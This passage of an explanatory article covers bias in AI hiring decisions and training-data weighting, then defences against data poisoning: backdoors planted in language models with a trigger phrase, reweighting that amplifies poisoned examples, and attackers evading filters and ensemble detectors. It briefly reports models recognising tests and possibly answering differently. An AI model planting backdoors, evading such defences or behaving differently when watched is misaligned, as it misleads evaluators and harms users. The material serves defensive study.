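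The product v·u measures how far an activation lies along the race direction. If the two groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes the candidates. The activation's components at right angles to it stay the same. The researchers edited gender in the same way, at every token and every layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

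The edit reduced the gaps on real résumés to below 2.5 points in every condition, and usually below 1, even though the directions came from short artificial scenarios. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and mentioned only a college alumni group. Several models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The models had probably inferred race from the college, and not just prestige or region, because a direction derived from other signals of race removed most of the gap.

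Comparing interview rates had shown that the decisions depended on race and gender, but not how. Editing the race direction and comparing the rates again showed that the model used this direction to choose candidates, which finding the direction alone would not have shown. Activation patching similarly tests whether an internal step affects an output.

An edit could also shrink a gap by damaging the model, for example by making it give everyone the same answer, but there was little sign of this. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to the weights, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

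### Why recent studies disagree

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about the size of the gaps and even about which group benefits.

| Study | What the model had to do | What differed between candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Offer an interview or not, often with company details | Name or college | Up to 12 points in favour of Black candidates; women also favoured |
| Gao, Jiang and Yan | Offer a phone screening or not | Name | 2023 model favours White and male names; later models favour Black and female names or show no clear gap |
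| Facchini | Decide how much to invest | Name, pronouns, university | Women get more in all 16 runs |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording | Men get 1.0–2.8% more |

Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models. Of the 13 released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant racial gap, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gender gap either. The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after 2023, but they tested only one model from 2023.

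Their race gaps run in the same direction as those of Karvonen and Marks but are much smaller. Their prompt named the company and the location, but it did not include a description of the company's culture, a demand for the top 10% or a warning against discrimination. The models were also mostly different, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The acceptance rate also limits the gap. If a model accepts only 1% of candidates overall and the groups are of equal size, the gap can't be larger than 2 percentage points.

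Keita and colleagues found a gender difference in the opposite direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, and five models estimated a salary for each version, acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. Male versions had the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. But the wording of the résumés also varied with identity. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", and the opening adjectives also followed stereotypes.

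The researchers therefore ran a follow-up on 300 résumés and four of the models, pairing each kind of name with each kind of wording to separate their effects. For DeepSeek acting as a regular recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.47%, and male-typed wording raised it by 1.03%, for a total of 2.50%. For GPT-4o-mini, the wording added 1.03%, but the male name had no significant effect. This removes much of the conflict with the study by Gao, Jiang and Yan, in which GPT-4o-mini called back women 1.85 points more often.

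Some of the conflict remains, because male names alone also raised the regular recruiter's estimates for Llama and Mistral. The type of question could explain this. A salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labour market in which women earn less than comparable men, while a callback is the model's own decision. Keita and colleagues did not ask for a hiring decision, so their data can't test this explanation.

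### What a name test can and cannot measure

Keita and colleagues note that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race, and because first names go in and out of fashion, they hint at age too. A gap in results between two sets of names may therefore partly reflect class or age. Using many names reduces the influence of any one, but doesn't help if most names in a group share the same associations. A model may also fail to recognise the intended group. Four models correctly identified at least 98.5% of the versions that Keita and colleagues wrote for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. In most of the remaining cases, the models answered that they could not tell.

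A model's answer in a test also differs from a hiring decision. In most of these studies the model considers one candidate at a time, while a real employer has a limited number of places and usually a person who makes the final choice. A model that scores women slightly lower could exclude many of them if the employer interviews only the top few applicants, or none if a recruiter reads every application. Leading models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, according to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), so they may respond differently to matched résumés than to real applications.

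As with group discrimination, effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average gap. In the study by Gao, Jiang and Yan, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured Black names by only 0.16 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs (11.7%), favouring the White-named candidate in 1,382 and the Black-named candidate in 1,421. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race. The model might react to a particular name, or its answer might change when the same prompt is repeated. A researcher can estimate how many differences arise in these ways by submitting some prompts twice and by comparing pairs of names from the same group.

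### New York's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. The law doesn't require a correspondence experiment. Auditors instead calculate an impact ratio from the results for different groups of applicants:

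impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the law sets no minimum. For tools that score applicants, auditors use the share of each group above the median score instead of the selection rate. This can miss a serious problem if an employer interviews only the top 5%, because men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone in that 5% is a man.

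Like a measure of group discrimination, an impact ratio can look fair even if the tool marks some applicants down for their race or sex. The audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so they don't measure bias based on age or disability.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 13 published audit reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that a company broke it.

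Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the missing data could often hide a ratio of selection rates below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 40 people whose sex is unknown. If all 40 are women, the tool selected 45 of 140 women and the true ratio is 0.64.

The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has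 agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

Better enforcement would bring more audits, but each could still be up to a year old. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, and a year later three were unavailable under the same name and access route. Providers gave anywhere from six months' notice of such changes to none. An employer could therefore have a valid audit for a model that no longer screens its applicants.

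## Weighting the training data against the model

A bias audit measures how a finished model treats each group, but doesn't show whether the same training data could have produced a better model. An assessor who can retrain the model can test this by changing how much each training example counts.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which counts every example equally, so a small group has little influence on the result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows this with Waterbirds, an image set in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it was least accurate.

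### The model and its opponent

The adversarial version adds an opponent, a procedure that sets the example weights to make the loss as large as possible while the model trains to make it small. With m groups, the objective is

min over θ, max over q, of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L₁(θ) is the average loss in group 1, and q₁ is that group's share of the total. Examples within a group count equally, so each of the n₁ examples in group 1 has an example weight of q₁/n₁.

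The opponent's shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise it could raise the loss without limit by scaling them up. The groups are also fixed in advance. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the opponent does best by giving the group with the highest loss a share of 1. Training the model against this opponent therefore means making the worst group's loss as low as possible.

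Without predefined groups, an unconstrained opponent would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss. A common solution is to cap each example's weight at 1/α times its ordinary value. With α = 0.2, no example can count more than five times as much as usual, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the 20% of examples with the highest losses.

An assessor can apply the same idea to a finished model without retraining it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) calculates the worst average loss over all subpopulations above a given size. Suppose four of ten applicants have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other six have losses of 0.1 each. The average loss is 1.5 for the worst 20% and 1.0 for the worst 40%. If the bank tolerates an average loss up to 1.0, the model is acceptable for any set of at least four of these applicants,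 but may not be for a smaller set.

Adversarial training also sets an opponent against the model, but the opponent changes the inputs while the example weights stay equal. For example, it may alter an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Developers can combine the two techniques. WARDEN, a method from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), first alters the inputs and then gives more weight to the altered examples with the highest losses.

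### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the bank sorts its past borrowers into four groups, by postcode and by whether they repaid, and gives each group a share of 25%. In each round, the opponent multiplies each group's share by e^loss, using that group's loss, then divides by the total so the shares add up to 1 again. The model trains with the new shares, which changes the losses for the next round.

| Group | Loss at the start | Share after round 1 | Loss after retraining | Share after round 2 |
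|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary postcode, repaid | 0.1 | 14% | 0.2 | 9% |
| Ordinary postcode, defaulted | 0.9 | 30% | 0.9 | 42% |
| Flagged postcode, repaid | 1.2 | 41% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Flagged postcode, defaulted | 0.2 | 15% | 0.3 | 11% |

For people in flagged postcodes who repaid, the first round gives 0.25 × e^1.2 = 0.83. The four products add up to 2.03, so their new share is 0.83 / 2.03 = 41%. In the second round, their product is 0.41 × e^0.5 = 0.68 and the total is 1.79, so their share falls to 38%.

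The opponent first concentrates weight on people in flagged postcodes who repaid, whom the original model would wrongly refuse. Their loss then drops from 1.2 to 0.5, so the data contained enough information to treat them better, and the original training had neglected them. The assessor should confirm this on records kept out of training, in case the model has merely memorised a few borrowers. The loss for people in ordinary postcodes who defaulted stays at 0.9 however heavily they are weighted, and by the second round they have the largest share of the weight. Perhaps nothing on the form predicts these defaults, or some of the records are wrong. The assessor should read those records before anyone uses the new model.

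The result also depends on the step size η, which the developer chooses, because in practice the multiplier is e^(η × loss). With η = 10, a single round would give one group 95% of the total, and with η = 0.01 the shares would hardly move from 25%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports the same two failures in fine-tuning language models, where too large a step produces a winner-take-all result and too small a step leaves something close to ordinary training.

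### From boosting to worst-group training

The idea of giving more weight to examples that a model gets wrong is older than modern neural networks. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites boosting, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, as a forerunner. Boosting trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the examples that classifier got wrong, trains another, and repeats. If the first classifier gets 20% of the examples wrong, each of those counts four times as much as each of the others in the next round, so together they make up half of the total weight. The final decision is a weighted vote of all the classifiers, whereas the min-max method produces one model.

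Sagawa and colleagues applied the min-max method to large neural networks, using data with known groups, and called it group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). At first it often made no difference. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without the opponent. The networks could fit every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the shares hardly mattered.

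The method worked once the researchers prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or penalising large model weights. They also compared it with fixed example weights that make every group count equally. These are the worst-group accuracies after tuning.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed example weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
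| MultiNLI, whether two sentences agree | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, fixed example weights overemphasised a rare group to the detriment of the others. The opponent avoids this because it stops increasing a group's share relative to the others once that group's loss is no longer higher than theirs. Training against the opponent slightly lowered average accuracy, for example from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

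Small groups remain easy to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This adds C/10 to the loss for a group of 100 examples and C/100 for a group of 10,000. In one setting, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Finding neglected groups without labels

Banks often don't know, or may not use, an applicant's protected attributes. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore replaced the table of group shares with a second model. This opponent takes an example's ordinary inputs and its correct label, and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. With n training examples, the example weight is then

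λᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Every example weight is at least 1, and the average is always 2. If four examples have f values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8.

The opponent can raise the weight of an example only by also raising the weight of similar examples. The simplest opponent, a linear one, worked best in these experiments, and a more flexible one would risk singling out random errors. The method thus uses proxies, which usually cause trouble in fairness work. In the loan data, an opponent that was not given the applicants' group could still find the pattern "flagged postcode, repaid".

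Lahoti and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On census data, the worst group's score rose from 0.867 to 0.881, and the smallest group's rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On law school data, the worst group's score rose by less than 0.01. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the worst group's score fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

Lahoti and colleagues' explanation is that the COMPAS labels are noisy and the groups are hard to identify from the other fields. A linear model could predict race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% and 94% on the other two datasets. NeurIPS accepted the paper but still called a clearer explanation critically important in its 2020 meta-review. Lahoti and colleagues also acknowledge a more practical difficulty. A bank that doesn't know anyone's group can't check whether the method helped.

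### How the methods compare now

Group DRO is still competitive on the standard tests. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, against 90.9% and 91.0% for the best methods in the comparison. On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, Group DRO scored 69.0%, compared with 72.9% for the best method and 58.6% for ordinary training.

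Results are less reliable away from these benchmarks. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that, on patient data, no method consistently beat ordinary training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image models with little data and very small minority groups. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and another method based on group labels. The validation sets also contained too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. A bank with few customers in one group would have the same problem.

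Shortcuts that save computation can lose much of the benefit. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 65.4% on Waterbirds when group DRO was applied only to a network's last layer. The published figure for training the whole network is 91.4%, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

For language models, the groups are usually sources of text, such as web pages, books and code. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that uses group DRO to decide how much of each source to include. DoReMi trains a small model and raises the share of sources on which its loss exceeds that of a reference model. Subtracting the reference loss is sensible because some text is hard for any model to predict. In the loan example, if a reference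 model also had a loss of 0.9 on the defaults in ordinary postcodes, the excess would be zero and those borrowers would not get extra weight.

DoReMi has done poorly at larger scale. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) compared ways of mixing sources for a model with 8 billion parameters, and DoReMi came last on English text, apparently because it gave most of the weight to web pages. According to *DomainPilot* (2026), DoReMi needs three times as much computation as normal training. Weighting individual examples takes much less computation, and *DataFlex* (2026) cites work in which giving higher-loss examples more weight improved language models. But these projects aim to improve average performance, so their success is only limited evidence that the method protects a neglected group.

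### Neglected, mislabelled or poisoned

An example can have a high loss because the model fits its group poorly, because its label is wrong, or because an attacker planted it. An opponent that uses only the loss can't distinguish these cases. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes developers giving difficult examples more weight to improve a model and giving noisy or poisoned examples less weight to protect it. The difficult examples may often be the same ones that are noisy or poisoned.

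Wrong labels alone can undo the benefit of group DRO. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds at random, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two kinds of bird.

Poisoning is more serious because the attacker chooses the examples. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers often collect training data from anonymous sources on the web, where anyone can leave corrupted files. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) had already found that giving groups of different sizes equal importance can make a model easier to poison.

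In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the CelebA training set, adding a trigger to photos and labelling them wrongly to plant a backdoor. They then used Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method selected 96.7% of the blond men, the group it was supposed to help, but also 99.9% of the poisoned photos. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time. When the researchers kept the poisoned photos in the training set but gave them no extra weight, the backdoor worked 0.3% of the time.

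The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, where the success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4%. For an attack that leaves the labels correct, the rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, which is one more target image out of 15.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, poisoned examples usually have a higher loss than any genuine group. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% in the group it finds easiest. If an attacker copies examples from that group and flips their labels, the model gives the new labels a probability of 5%, for a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0. A neglected group whose correct labels get a probability of 30% has a loss of 1.2. Raising the threshold for extra weight would therefore exclude the neglected group before the poisoned examples.

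Defences against poisoning can make the opposite mistake and delete legitimate minority examples. EPIc, one such defence, deletes training examples that look isolated from the rest. It stopped the backdoor on CelebA, but it also deleted most of the images of blond men, and worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers protected that group from deletion. Running EPIc together with Just Train Twice did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, and looser settings left enough poison for Just Train Twice to amplify.

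### Discarding the highest losses

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the opponent should ignore the most extreme examples. At each training step, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, then applies the min-max method to the rest. With 1,000 loan records, ε = 1% and α = 10%, it discards the 10 records with the highest losses and concentrates on the next 99.

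Zhai and colleagues removed 1,000 high-loss records from the 5,049 in the COMPAS training set to show that outliers were causing the trouble. Min-max training, which had been erratic and worse than ordinary training, became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the problems returned. On the full CelebA data, discarding outliers raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training.

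This method handles occasional bad labels well but is weaker against an attack. Blond men make up only about 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a developer who discards 1% to remove poison could discard the whole group. The right ε depends on how much of the data is bad, which a developer rarely knows, and Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. They tested outliers and random label errors, not deliberate poisoning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from corrupted data.

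Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, trusted set of examples from the neglected groups. It doesn't use the loss at all. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets little weight. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy was still 85.3%. But somebody has to assemble the trusted set, with correct labels and examples from every group that matters.

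An assessor, unlike a developer, doesn't need a reweighted model that can be deployed, and can use it just to decide which examples to read. At the rates that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured on CelebA, Just Train Twice would select about 11% of the photos, and about 9% of those would be poisoned, compared with 1% of the full set. A person could recognise many of the poisoned photos by their wrong labels. If the attacker has left the labels correct, reading the examples may reveal nothing, and the assessor would need other evidence, such as a comparison between models trained with and without the suspect data.

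## Comparing models that differ in their data or weights

An attack usually works better on some models than on others. Poisoned training examples affect only the models that trained on them, and an altered photo that fools one network may not fool another. An assessor can therefore build several models that ought to agree and investigate the cases where they don't. Disagreement alone doesn't prove an attack, because models also disagree about borderline cases that nobody has tampered with. The comparison can also miss an attack that affects every model in the same way.

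### Training with and without a suspect batch

The simplest comparison is between a model trained with some suspect data and one trained without it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) used this comparison to protect SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words are common in spam. A simulated attacker sent junk mail full of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate messages. Once the attacker's emails made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter would have been useless to most users.

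The defence is called Reject On Negative Impact. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters on 20 messages, with and without the suspect email, and tested them on 50 other messages. If the email made the filter clearly worse, they left it out of the training data. This greatly reduced the damage, partly because an email that contains most of the dictionary does a lot of harm by itself.

A more careful attacker can evade this defence. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that the defence needs a large set of clean test messages, depends on the choice of threshold, and measures overall accuracy rather than harm to one target. Nelson and colleagues had also simulated an attacker who wants to block a single message, such as a competitor's bid, which a general test set is unlikely to contain. Using 300 attack emails and correctly guessing only 30% of the message's words, the attacker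 changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

Testing examples one at a time also misses poisoning that works only with many examples. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker has planted 300, adding one to clean data has no effect, and removing one from the poisoned data leaves 299, which is still enough for the attack to work.

For the loan model, the assessor can test a whole batch of records at once. Suppose the original records contain one approval and one refusal for the same kind of applicant in a flagged postcode, and a new batch adds two more such refusals. As in the earlier example with unequal example weights, the weight on h2 moves from −1 to about −2.1, and the model starts refusing these applicants. Training with and without the batch shows that the batch caused the change, but not whether the refusals were fraudulent. If the test set has no applicants from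 flagged postcodes, the two models will have the same accuracy on it.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to limit the damage without identifying the bad examples. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
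2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. For a new input, let every model vote and choose the label with the most votes. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

Under Levine and Feizi's rule, adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. If examples were instead assigned to the parts in turn, inserting one would push all the later ones into different parts and could change every model.

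The guarantee assumes the worst about that vote, namely that it moves from the leading label to the runner-up. Each changed vote then reduces the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the leader still wins after r changes as long as

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 to approve a loan.

| Training examples added or removed | Worst possible vote | Result |
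|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38–12 | Approve |
| 12 | 26–24 | Approve |
| 13 | 25–25 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 14 | 24–26 | Refuse |

Adding or removing 12 examples can't change the answer, and 13 such changes can do so only if ties go to "refuse". Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the edited version may land in a different part. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if at most six examples are edited.

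The bank can use this result even if its training data isn't clean. If an attacker added up to 12 of the training examples, the vote would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The guarantee is only that the attacker didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

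Even a unanimous vote of k models tolerates at most k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee requires splitting the training data into many parts. Each model then has less data to learn from, as Levine and Feizi's results show. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee.

| Images | Parts | Average images per part | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
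|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photos in 10 classes | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photos in 10 classes | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photos in 10 classes | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn a fair amount about digits from fifty examples, but very little about photos. With 1,000 parts, the vote classifies fewer than half of the photos correctly even without an attack.

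The models lose much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version kept 89.0% accuracy on the photos and tolerated 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees than the general method by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be limited, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

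### How many parts would stop 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) examines how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

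Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of its training tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one. Comparing the accuracy of models trained with and without the documents would not reveal the poisoning either, unless the test included the trigger.

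For the voting guarantee to cover 250 added documents, the leading answer must be ahead by more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. If they split in the same proportion as 38 to 12, it takes about 960. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens into 501 parts would leave about 520 million in each. Souly and colleagues trained with roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and at that rate each part would be enough for a model of only 26 million parameters, about 1/500 of the original size.

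This calculation is probably far too pessimistic, because the guarantee assumes that one bad document is enough to take over a model. If taking over a model requires more than 100 documents, 250 can take over at most two models, however the attacker distributes them. Five models that would otherwise agree would then outvote the attacker by at least three to two. To change a 38–12 vote, the attacker would have to take over at least 13 models, which would require more than 1,300 documents.

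A developer should treat the smaller number as an estimate, because it comes from one kind of backdoor and another might need fewer documents. With five parts, each model would have 52 billion tokens, well within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. With 50 parts, each would have 5.2 billion, slightly less than their smallest training set. Still, the finding is better news for voting than for most defences. If the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stays constant as data sets grow, a developer with more data can split it into more parts, and an attacker would then need more poisoned documents to win the vote.

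Voting on generated text is harder than voting on labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that the guarantee for each token assumes all earlier tokens are unchanged. If an attacker changes one, the models vote on different text from then on. Many changes are also harmless, such as a different opening word, so Ghitu and Wicker calculate how much poisoning it would take to produce a particular harmful token.

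Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to one token, 18 to another and 12 to a harmful one. Changing two votes can put the runner-up in the lead. But if five votes switch to the harmful token, it has 17 and the other two share 33, so one of them has at least 17 and the harmful token can at best tie. In tests, voting reduced the success rate of backdoors from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every model has to run for every token.

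The guarantee depends on how many examples were changed, regardless of who changed them or why. Defences tuned to one kind of poisoning are less dependable. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted several backdoors in one model at the same time. With existing defences in place, the attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on small photos and 84% on traffic signs.

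Alex and colleagues' own defence compares successive versions of a single model as it trains. It records the loss on each example after every pass through the data, then discards the examples whose loss records are least like those of 250 examples known to be clean. It is designed to catch both poisoned examples that are unusually easy to learn and those that are unusually hard. It reduced the attacks' success rates to 8% and 10%. But it always discards 40% of the training data, and only about 8% of the photos were poisoned, so at least four in five of the discarded photos were clean. These could easily include rare but genuine examples, as happened when EPIc deleted most of the photos of blond men.

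### Networks trained to disagree

An attacker who can't touch the training data may instead make small changes to the input of a finished model. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks to agree on normal images and disagree on disturbed ones. Their loss is

loss = (average error on clean images) + λ × (average agreement on randomly disturbed images)

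The agreement between two networks is found by multiplying the probabilities they give to each label and adding up the results. If both give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one instead gives "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%, the agreement is 0.18. The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages agreement.

For each new image, every network ranks the labels, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next, and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each label and rejects the image if the lowest total is above a set limit. If four networks put "cat" first and the fifth puts it third, the total for "cat" is 2, which was the limit used for handwritten digits. The table shows how often the detector rejected each kind of image.

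| Image | Digits | Small photos |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| With harmless random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Altered in one large step | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Altered in many small steps | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| Altered as little as possible | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Altered by a stronger method, with full knowledge of the networks | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Altered by the same method, without regard to the detector | 3.4% | 6.4% |

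The last row is the most worrying, because the attacker did not account for the defence. On digits, the networks still labelled 81.6% of the attacked images correctly, so most of the attacks failed. On photos, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 48.4% and the detector rarely raised an alarm, so the networks must often have agreed on a wrong label.

An attacker who does know about the detector can try to produce both a wrong label and high agreement. In one test of this on photos, accuracy fell to 26.4%, and the detector caught only 27.1% of the images. The detector also rejects about a third of images with harmless noise, so it would wrongly reject many photos from an ordinary poor-quality camera.

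### Disturbing a network to test an input

Model mutation testing needs only one trained network. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made many slightly damaged copies of a network, for example by reversing the signs of the weights of a few neurons. They kept the copies that retained at least 90% of the original's accuracy and calculated

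label change rate = (copies that give a different label from the original) / (all copies)

Many attacks alter an input just enough to change its label, which leaves it close to the boundary between two labels. Damaging the network moves that boundary slightly. In the loan model, reducing the weight on h1 from 1 to 0.97 lowers a score of 2.05 to 1.99, which turns an approval into a refusal. An applicant with a score of 5 drops to 4.85 and is still approved.

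For normal digits, 3.9% of the copies changed the label. For altered digits, the average was between 28% and 59%, depending on the attack. The rate was also high, at 33%, for unaltered digits that the model mislabeled, so a high rate is better evidence of an unreliable answer than of an attack.

Wang and colleagues didn't fix the number of copies in advance. They used a sequential test, which compares two possible label change rates, p₀ just above the alarm threshold and p₁ just below it. After n copies, of which z changed the label, the test calculates

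ratio = p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / (p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ)

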